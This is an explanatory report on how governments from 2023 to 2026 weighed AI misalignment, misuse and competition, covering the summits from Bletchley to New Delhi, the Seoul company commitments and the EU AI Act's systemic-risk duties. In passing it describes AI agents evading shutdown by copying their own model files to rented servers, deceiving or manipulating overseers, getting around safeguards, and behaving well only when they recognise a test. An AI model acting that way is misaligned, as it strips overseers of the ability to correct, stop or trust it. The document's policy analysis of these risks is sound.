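# How governments weighed AI misalignment, misuse and competition from 2023 to 2026

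## What do misalignment, misuse and competition mean in policy, and how can their weight be measured?

Three concerns recur in government policy on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Misalignment is what researchers call it when AI systems act against the intentions of the people who build and use them. Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to do harm. Talk of competition mostly reflects the worry that a country will fall behind its rivals in wealth or military strength because they develop or adopt AI faster. Since 2023 governments have taken up all three concerns, chiefly for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The concerns call for different measures but draw on the same officials, money and legislative time, so it matters how much weight a government gives each.

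Several kinds of actor weigh these concerns. Leaders and ministers agree on joint statements at international summits, but these have no legal force. State AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models and study their risks. Executives (presidents, prime ministers and their departments) set strategy and direct agencies. Legislatures write laws and approve budgets. Regulators apply those laws to companies, and can demand documents or impose fines where the law allows.

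### Misalignment, loss of control and misuse

The closest thing to a shared vocabulary comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the first AI summit, held in 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. It defines misalignment as an AI system's tendency to use its abilities against human intentions, values or norms. In one small experiment it describes, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but differed from the one its developers intended. No one lost control of the agent in this experiment. Misalignment is a trait of a system, and a system can have it even when people can still switch it off.

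Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside effective human control and people find control hard or impossible to regain. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision) might copy its own model files onto rented computers in several countries, so that shutting down the original no longer stops it. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the access to do so. Experts differ widely on how likely that combination is. Some think it implausible, and others treat human extinction as a possible result.

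Misalignment is the cause that experts most often have in mind, but a person might also instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe humans should have less of it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, add malfunctions that involve no misalignment.

Misuse is simpler to define, because the bad intention belongs to a person. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. They distinguish the two risks by the adversary, which is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. They also distinguish misalignment from mistakes, such as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that it needs maintenance.

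Reducing the risk of misalignment does not necessarily reduce the risk of misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that future generally intelligent AI agents could be catastrophic if misaligned, and that aligned ones would still create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse, although methods that avoid this are possible in principle. A system that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a malicious user unless something else stops it. A government that funds research on making models follow instructions is therefore addressing misalignment, but may not be reducing the risk of misuse.

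### Why official texts blur them

*The Bletchley Declaration* (2023), the first summit's joint statement, published by the UK government, attributes substantial risks to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" in a single sentence. The two are paired partly because of drafting habits and partly because the same AI skill can contribute to either danger.

Officials and companies use "dangerous capabilities" to mean things a model can do that could lead to serious harm. Hacking is the standard example. A model that can find and exploit a flaw in a bank's servers is useful to a criminal. Bengio and colleagues also count hacking among the abilities that would let an AI system fend off attempts to regain control of it. A state institute that tests how well a model hacks is therefore gathering evidence on both misuse and misalignment, and the test alone does not show which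 risk led the government to fund it.

The countermeasure is usually a better clue to whether a policy addresses misuse or misalignment. Against human adversaries, Shah and colleagues propose training models to refuse harmful requests, restricting risky models to vetted users, and protecting the model's files from theft. Against a misaligned system, they propose treating the system as an untrusted insider, an idea from computer security, by limiting its access and monitoring what it does. Vetting users achieves little if the problem is the system's own aims. The countermeasure can still be a misleading clue, because monitoring helps against both risks and a real case may involve both. For example, Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its model files.

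The word "security" adds to the confusion because sources use it differently. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines an AI system's security as its resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks, and its safety as the broader property of being unlikely to cause harm. In January 2026 CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked companies and researchers for advice on AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) includes misalignment among security risks. It lists models that nobody has tampered with but which "otherwise pursue misaligned objectives", along with hostile data that corrupts or hijacks a model and backdoors planted in it. But NIST told respondents that it did not want feedback on the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, a form of misuse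 that it treats in separate guidance.

"Systemic risk" can mislead in the same way. EU law uses it for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, while Bengio and colleagues use it for AI's effects on society, such as those on jobs.

### Control by whom, and at what level

Two texts can both use the term "loss of control" and mean different events. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize much of the literature for discussing loss of control without first defining control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. One group can have control where another has lost it, and a loss at a low level does not necessarily carry over to a higher one.

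Definitions of loss of control differ over whose control must be lost. Suppose an agent evades its developer's shutdown command and keeps running on a rented server, but the server's owner can still cut the power. Bengio and colleagues apply the term loss of control only to systems outside *anyone's* control, so this case would not qualify. According to the California Assembly's analysis of Senate Bill 53, the state's frontier AI law, a catastrophic risk can arise from a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The case would therefore fit, even though the server's owner could cut the power, if the agent went on to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing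 the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", without specifying which humans.

Definitions of loss of control vary just as much in severity. Stix and colleagues compared definitions from laws, expert statements and research papers and found no agreed meaning. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has one of the broadest, which includes a system that deviates from rules set by its operators. Read literally, that could cover an airline's chatbot that offers discounts against company policy, as in an Air Canada incident cited by Chin and colleagues. Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees. Deviation does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The chatbot is a deviation at most. If the term "loss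 of control" applies only when control is hard or impossible to regain, it starts at the bounded degree, and a law that uses the term may or may not be meant for cases that severe.

### Two senses of competition

Governments can treat winning the competition as a goal, and justify work on risk partly because it helps them win. In its notice on AI agents, NIST says one reason for its interest is that security problems could hold back adoption that would otherwise "advance U.S. economic competitiveness".

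Competition can also be a danger, more clearly called "race dynamics." *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists "competitive dynamics" as a risk, in which developers or states rush for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe, error-prone systems. Bengio and colleagues explain that a company that delays a model for further testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Governments face a similar choice when they believe that other countries are not taking comparable precautions.

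The two senses of competition support opposing policies. A minister who wants to win has a reason to remove duties that slow domestic companies, while one who fears race dynamics has a reason to seek limits that bind every competitor at once. Both could say that "AI is now a field of intense international competition", so listeners could tell them apart only by the measures they propose. Some officials hold both views and argue that their own country must lead because a rival would be less careful.

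Direct evidence on how much racing makes people careless is scarce, so the effect is less certain than the argument suggests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had volunteers play a development race in pairs, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was higher, but they found no difference between 60 and 90 percent. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

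A pattern appeared only after further exploration of the data. Players chose the unsafe option more often after their rival had done so, and when they were behind. The link with the rival's last move held across the analyses, but the effect of position was statistically significant in one version and not in another. Every player had a competitor, so the experiment can't show how people would behave without a race. It gives some support to the idea that recklessness in one player encourages it in a rival, but its subjects were volunteers in a game, so it is weak evidence of how a ministry or a company would behave.

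### Five levels of weight

Weight is the priority a government gives to a concern. Statements are the easiest sign of it to produce and to observe, so a fair measure has to include what governments do after making them. The table sets out five levels, with a reason for caution at each.

| Level | What a government has done | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Named | Mentioned the concern in a declaration, strategy or other official text | The mention may be one clause among dozens |
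| Assigned | Put the concern in the remit of a ministry, institute or regulator | A long remit may leave it at the bottom of the pile |
| Funded | Given money or staff to work on it | Budgets seldom separate one AI risk from another |
| Required | Placed a legal duty on companies or agencies | The duty may cover few firms or start years later |
| Enforced | Investigated, fined, blocked or otherwise acted | A blank record may mean that nobody has yet broken the rule |

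Documents that name a risk differ in how fully they address it. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) score a risk low if a document mentions it in a few sentences without any measure against it, and high if the document sets out measures with clear procedures. They warn that counts of this kind show attention on paper, not whether governance works.

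An invented country, Norland, shows how much a country's scores can differ between levels. Its prime minister has signed three summit declarations that mention loss of control, and its national AI strategy has a chapter on the subject, so Norland gets the top score on the first level. The strategy assigns the subject to the national standards office, which already follows eleven other AI topics and has two of its 90 employees working on loss of control. No Norlandic law requires developers to test for it, report incidents or keep a means of shutdown, and no official has ever questioned a company about it, so Norland scores zero on the last level.

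AI-assisted fraud gets a single line in the same strategy. But Norland has a police unit of 60 officers for it, banks must report it by law, and prosecutors brought 14 cases last year. Judged by Norland's actions, fraud is its first concern, even though its speeches put loss of control first.

A concern need not pass through the levels in order. A state institute may test a model because the developer has agreed, without any law requiring it, and a legislature may create a duty that no regulator has the staff to check. Existing law also treats the three concerns differently. Fraud and computer intrusion were crimes before anyone used AI for them, so police can act on misuse without AI-specific statutes. Competition as a goal rarely needs a prohibition, because a government can pursue it with subsidies, procurement and trade rules. Misalignment has no comparable older offence. Victims may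 be able to sue for some of the harm it causes, but Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because harm is hard to trace to one design choice and because developers, deployers and users share responsibility.

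## What did the international summits say about loss of control, from Bletchley to New Delhi?

Summit declarations reach only the first of the five levels of weight, where governments name a concern. They are still useful evidence because the US, China and the EU have all agreed to few documents on advanced AI, and because readers can compare the concerns governments were willing to name together in 2023 and in 2026.

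Four summits took place from 2023 to 2026. The British hosts called the first, at Bletchley Park, the AI Safety Summit. The word "safety" was left out of the later titles, which were the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Delegates to the first summit had a UK government discussion paper, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023), as a briefing. It covered general-purpose systems but not powerful specialized ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The main dangers it described were misuse, social harms and loss of control. The UK government attached a notice that the paper did not represent government policy, so it raised loss of control for discussion without endorsing the paper's view of it.

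An online post, *UK Government publishes "Frontier AI: capabilities and risks" Discussion Paper*, quotes the main passages of the paper, which took a cautious view. The paper reported that many experts saw losing control of advanced general-purpose AI systems as a real possibility, and one that could be permanent and catastrophic. Others doubted that anyone would ever build AI agents capable enough for that to happen. For a catastrophe to follow, AI systems would also need some control over things that matter on a large scale, such as military or financial systems, whether people handed it over or the systems gained it themselves. The paper called this a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

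The summit also devoted a roundtable to loss of control, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023). Elsewhere in the summaries, the chairs recorded that the promise of benefits was no reason to skip or rush safety testing, which is in effect a worry about race dynamics. They noted that nobody can withdraw an openly released model that turns out to have dangerous capabilities. They raised this mainly about misuse, but it would apply equally to a misaligned model.

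The Bletchley Declaration mentions control twice. The first passage links "unintended issues of control" to "alignment with human intent", which amounts to misalignment, and attributes the problem partly to capabilities that nobody fully understands. In the second, the signatories encourage developers to be open about how they measure and limit harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". Misuse comes first in both passages, and the fields that worried the signatories most were cybersecurity and biotechnology, where it is easier to picture a malicious person than a wayward system. Still, they recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", which covers both misuse and loss of control.

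The governments set themselves a modest agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing policies at home. They accepted that those policies might differ from country to country.

The Bletchley declaration also covers much besides frontier risk. It opens with AI in housing, employment, health and justice, then turns to bias, privacy and fairness, and welcomes policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. These concerns, which later summits would put first, appear alongside the declaration's passages on catastrophe.

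Twenty-eight countries and the EU backed the Bletchley Declaration, including the US, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The summit also led to two practical projects, which the UK government announced in a statement to Parliament. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, would lead a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, and a new national AI Safety Institute would test models. Both projects had successors that outlasted the summit's agenda.

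### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit produced three texts that differ a good deal in who agreed to them and how much they cover loss of control.

In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals and expressed support for AI safety institutes. They mentioned a broad range of risks but did not name misuse, misalignment or loss of control.

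Ministers were much more specific the next day. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), backed by 27 countries and the EU, gives misuse and loss of control a paragraph each. On misuse, ministers recognized that a model could pose severe risks by helping non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. On loss of control, they recognized that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They said a model might do this by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission.

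The word "propensity" matters here, since misuse requires only the capability. The ministers seem to have understood the difference, because they went on to acknowledge "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly capable AI agents. No other declaration from the four summits contains the word "misalignment" or describes in such detail what losing control would involve.

Even so, the hosts' publicity leaned towards misuse. The summary at the top of the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives biological and chemical weapons as its example of a severe risk and does not mention evasion of oversight. China, which had signed at Bletchley, is not on the ministers' list, and neither are Brazil and Ireland. The most explicit text on loss of control was therefore issued without one of the two countries that lead in building frontier models.

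Ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe unless someone reduces them. They aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

### What a threshold commits a company to

The third text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came from companies. Sixteen agreed to it on the summit's opening day, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, China's Zhipu.ai and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. More joined later, and the hosts updated the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), three days before the Paris summit opened. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counted 20 organizations, including the chipmaker NVIDIA.

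The commitments center on thresholds. A threshold is a point, set in advance by a company, past which it would consider a model's severe risks intolerable unless it had adequately reduced them. The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents.

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a model that can, in tests, copy itself to outside servers and keep running for a week after its operators try to stop it. The developer has to publish that threshold, explain how it chose it, and give examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. It has to check each model against the threshold and monitor how close it is getting. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer may go on only if it judges that its safeguards keep the remaining risk below the threshold. If no safeguard can do that, it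 has promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

As written, this is a serious promise. Beth Barnes, head of the model evaluation group METR, welcomed it as a set of "red lines", and Bengio was glad that companies had committed to halt models that posed extreme risks.

But the company itself picks the risks, sets the threshold, runs or commissions the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Governments and other trusted parties may give their views on the threshold "as appropriate". The company can change its approach later if it publicly explains why. It may also keep details from the public if they are commercially sensitive enough, although it should still share more with its home government. If a company released a model past its own threshold, the British and Korean governments could criticize it, but the commitments give nobody the power to block the release,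 impose a fine or even demand the test results.

The commitments also do not require any company to set a threshold for loss of control. They refer to a model's "foreseeable use and misuse" and to severe risks in general, but do not mention misalignment or the evasion of oversight. A company could publish thresholds only for biological weapons and cyberattacks and still comply. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, saw this gap or a similar one. In comments for the British press release, Zeng asked for thresholds that ensure "meaningful, effective and sufficient human control" and that work across companies and countries.

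Several supporters treated the commitments as a first step towards law. Bengio expected that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, thought they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

### Paris, February 2025

Companies were due to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and ministers had hoped to have shared thresholds ready to consider there. The leaders' statement, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, has no passage on thresholds. Its signatories affirmed six priorities:

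- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation, without the concentration of markets in a few firms
- good effects on work and labour markets
- sustainability for people and the planet
- international cooperation on governance

France and its partners launched a platform for public-interest AI, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and planned a network of observatories on jobs.

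The Paris statement has one paragraph on safety, three sentences long. In it the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the companies' voluntary commitments and promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", which is the only use of the word "risks" in the statement. The statement keeps Bletchley's social and economic subjects but omits misuse as well as misalignment. It does not mention biotechnology or cybersecurity, the two fields that had worried governments most in 2023.

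Fifty-eight countries, including China, are on the list of signatories that Canada published, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The US and the UK declined to sign, and four other Bletchley countries (Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye) are also missing from the list.

The British government explained its refusal to sign the declaration several times, in nearly the same words. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the culture minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the UK agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and thought it did not adequately address "harder questions around national security". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reported that Downing Street had said on the day that the statement did not reflect the UK's position on "opportunity and security".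 Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. This may be because the government was objecting to what the statement left out. It named national security as an omission, but not loss of control.

The US gave no reasons for declining to sign, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal publication. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports wide speculation that the statement's language on diversity and inclusivity was part of the cause, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

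Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said he would talk about "AI opportunity" instead (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple a growing industry, which the Los Angeles Times took as a rebuke to the EU (*JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, 2025). Much of the rest of his speech was about competition as a goal. He said the US was the leader in AI, "and our administration plans to keep it that way" (quoted in the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*). According to the German broadcaster DW, he also warned other countries against cheap technology from authoritarian states, saying that to accept it "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

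That last argument is about control in a sense, but Vance feared that a rival state would get into a country's information infrastructure, and his remedy was to buy American. After Vance had left, President Emmanuel Macron of France, who also wanted to cut red tape, argued that trustworthy AI still needed regulation.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India's summit was the first of the series held in the Global South, and its declaration drew the most support. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as endorsers, along with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The US, the UK and China endorsed it, as did Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine.

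The New Delhi declaration contains nothing on loss of control, and the words "risk", "safety" and "misuse" do not appear in it. Most of its sections cover access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency. A short section on "Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest to the agenda of the earlier summits. In it, governments noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important", whereas at Bletchley they had affirmed that deepening their understanding of potential risks was "especially urgent". They also recognized voluntary industry-led measures, technical solutions, and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". Another voluntary measure they recognized was the "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. It could in principle include tests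 for misalignment, but governments didn't ask for any in the declaration.

The companies also made new commitments, two of which Nolan (2026) describes in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Companies agreed to publish anonymized data on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to test their systems better in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect. Both commitments are useful, and better testing in a language such as Bengali may well prevent harm, but neither involves a threshold or would lead a company to hold back a dangerous model.

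When people at the summit talked about control, they mostly worried about losing it to companies or other countries rather than to AI. Nolan reports that the US and China together have about 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and delegates from elsewhere worried about depending on it. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, argued that every government and hospital needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", because an outside provider could withdraw its service at any moment. In his example, a customer loses control to a supplier or the supplier's government. Bengio similarly spoke about countries that might use AI to dominate others.

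The US responded by offering itself as the supplier. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, rejected centralized global oversight and urged countries to build their own capabilities on top of US technology. On the sidelines, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains meant to counter Chinese AI efforts. Competition shaped much of the week's business, though the declaration does not include it as a goal.

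The EU signed all five government texts. The others' record is more uneven.

| Text | Passage on loss of control | US | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "Issues of control", mentioned twice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | None | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | A paragraph on evading human oversight | Yes | No | Yes |
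| Paris statement, 2025 | None | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bletchley was the only summit where the US and China both signed a text that mentions loss of control. The US declined to sign the Paris text but signed the one in New Delhi. Kratsios's speech suggests that US policy on global oversight had not softened. The New Delhi text consisted of voluntary platforms and shared aspirations, so the US could sign it without agreeing to anything it objected to. The same is probably true of most of the 92 signatories.

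### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit, on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after it, in 2028. Swissinfo (2026) reported this order from New Delhi. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The summit's two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reported in August that the Swiss government had put the cost of the event at nearly 6 million francs and had chosen Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to carry out its plans.

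The word "safe" is back, and loss of control could fit under the second priority, but the announcements don't place it there. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that when Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge, spoke about threats from AI in July 2026, he named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. He wanted the summit to press for participation by all countries, including developing ones. He was speaking at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance, which came out of the broader agenda and drew people from more than 170 countries. The signatories in Paris had reaffirmed their commitment to the dialogue.

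### What outlived the change of agenda

The report that Britain commissioned at Bletchley continued after the summit and now gives governments their most careful joint account of loss of control. An interim version was ready for Seoul, where ministers looked forward to the final one. Bengio and about a hundred other experts published the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. They called loss of control a hypothetical scenario and reported broad agreement that the systems of the time could not cause it. They found that experts disagreed widely about how likely it was over the following several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it modestly likely but worth attention because the harm would be so severe.

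In the second edition, published in February 2026 just before the New Delhi summit, Bengio and colleagues again described a divided field, but they had more experimental evidence to report. They saw early signs of the relevant capabilities in the systems of that time, though not at levels that would allow a loss of control. They also warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use. This makes tests less reliable, because a model that recognizes a test can behave well only while the test lasts.

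Between the 2023 discussion paper and the 2026 edition, the experts' disagreement about how likely loss of control is hardly narrowed, but the evidence changed. In 2023 the drafters had mostly argued about what future systems might do. By 2026 the reviewers could point to measured behaviour in existing systems that could contribute to loss of control. Over the same period, leaders gave the risk less attention in their summit texts. The leaders in Paris and New Delhi did not mention the report in their declarations, although each edition had been timed for those meetings. The Paris signatories did back a new scientific panel at the UN.

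A network of state AI institutes also survived, under another name. At Bletchley, governments resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* reported that the ten countries and the EU that signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul added a statement of intent to bring their publicly backed institutes together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US as chair and without China. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then the UK and the US had both removed "safety" from the names of their institutes.

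The network's new name describes a method and does not specify what members measure. It covers evaluations of how well a model writes malicious code and of whether the model deceives its overseers. This breadth has probably helped the network last, since American officials who do not want to discuss AI safety can still discuss measurement. However, the name no longer commits members to studying what the ministers in Seoul described. Researchers outside government kept that subject on the international agenda through efforts such as the Singapore Consensus of 2025, a list of research priorities for AI safety.

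### The case for the wider agenda, and the complaint against it

Those who favour the wider agenda start from the fact that very few countries have a company that trains frontier models. The others have little influence over how these models behave, but they can influence whether their schools and clinics have AI tools that work in local languages, whether their workers have the skills to use them, and whether a foreign supplier can cut them off. In New Delhi, the endorsers called affordable connectivity a prerequisite for using AI, and for governments whose citizens lack it, a summit about rogue frontier models is largely about technology that belongs to others.

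A related argument is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made this argument as early as the Seoul summit, saying he was encouraged that attention had moved since Bletchley to "the most pressing concerns", such as disinformation, data security and bias. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* makes the case for the next summit in similar terms. It says that alarmist narratives, along with fears about jobs, disinformation and monopolies, have shaken public confidence, and expresses hope that Geneva can move on from polarized debates about "doom or blind acceleration".

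The New Delhi list gives this some support, since about three times as many countries endorsed its text on access and skills as endorsed Bletchley's. However, the hosts at Bletchley invited only a small group, while India invited countries much more widely, so the lists don't show that governments would have refused to endorse a text with a paragraph on loss of control.

People who work on AI safety complain that this paragraph was cut for no good reason. RUSI reports that they went to Paris expecting priorities to shift, but also expecting governments to respect the process begun at Bletchley. After New Delhi, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that participants had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever" in the corridors. None of this appeared in the official outcome. Some policymakers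 thought the Indian summit was more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting, and traced the change to Paris, where they believed priorities had begun to shift from governance to commerce.

The defence gives a good reason for including development, jobs and access in these texts, but a weaker one for dropping loss of control. The Bletchley signatories covered both digital divides and catastrophic harm in a declaration of a few pages, and the ministers in Seoul gave safety, innovation and inclusivity a section each. Countries without frontier developers also have reason to care about loss of control. If a system escaped human control, the harm would not stop at the borders of the country that built it, and a summit is one of the few places where Kenya or Chile can ask the US and China about their precautions.

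A better explanation for the omission may be the need for agreement. Drafters who want signatures from the US, China and some 90 others can keep only what nobody strongly objects to, and after Vance's speech they had good reason to expect the US to object to language about safety. This is an inference, since the drafts and negotiations are not public. If so, the omission reveals little about how worried any one government was. Brakel's remark about the corridors supports this reading, although Brakel is a campaigner with a stake in the subject.

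## What does EU law require about loss of control?

In Seoul, companies could decide which severe risks deserved a threshold. EU law includes a similar procedure, and companies that follow the official guidance must include loss of control. The law's binding articles do not use that term, but they impose a broad duty to address "systemic risk". The link between that duty and loss of control comes from the preamble, which explains what lawmakers intended, and from a voluntary code of practice.

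### Which models carry the extra duties

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Regulation 2024/1689) of 2024 mainly regulates uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and adds duties for those with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale, for example from one model to the thousands of products that other companies build on it. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models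 improve.

Because capability is hard to measure directly, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as a multiplication). A cluster of chips performing 10^18 of these every second would pass that number after about 116 days. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission can update the criteria as the technology develops and must publish a list of the models concerned.

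The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act sets out what it should consider:

- the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model)
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training, or its cost, duration or energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
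- test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

A model's autonomy and access to tools matter a great deal for loss of control, but under EU law they only help determine whether the model is covered. The law does not impose a separate duty on developers whose models are unusually autonomous.

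Article 55 gives the developer of a covered model four duties. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, sale or use. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

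### Control in the preamble

Recital 110 of the AI Act, one of the 180 numbered paragraphs that precede the articles, refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase taken from the Bletchley Declaration. It attributes the concern to "international approaches". The recital also covers models that copy themselves or train other models, as well as weapons, hacking, bias and disinformation.

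Recitals create no duties, but judges use them to interpret the articles. Recital 110 makes it hard for a company to argue that loss of control falls outside "systemic risk", though it does not establish what the company has to do about that risk.

Article 14 of the AI Act is the binding article that most closely addresses loss of control. It requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems and halt them with a "stop" button or something similar. But the Act uses "high-risk" to refer to sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so an unreleased frontier model running experiments in a laboratory does not qualify, even if it is dangerous.

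### The Code of Practice, step by step

The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Two of its three chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, the Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk.

A signatory first writes a framework describing how it will keep systemic risks acceptable. It then identifies the risks of each model. It has some freedom in choosing them, but it must always assess four, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

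| Risk | What the Code describes |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | A model makes attacks or accidents easier or more damaging |
| Cyber offence | A model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks easier or more damaging |
| Harmful manipulation | A model helps distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |

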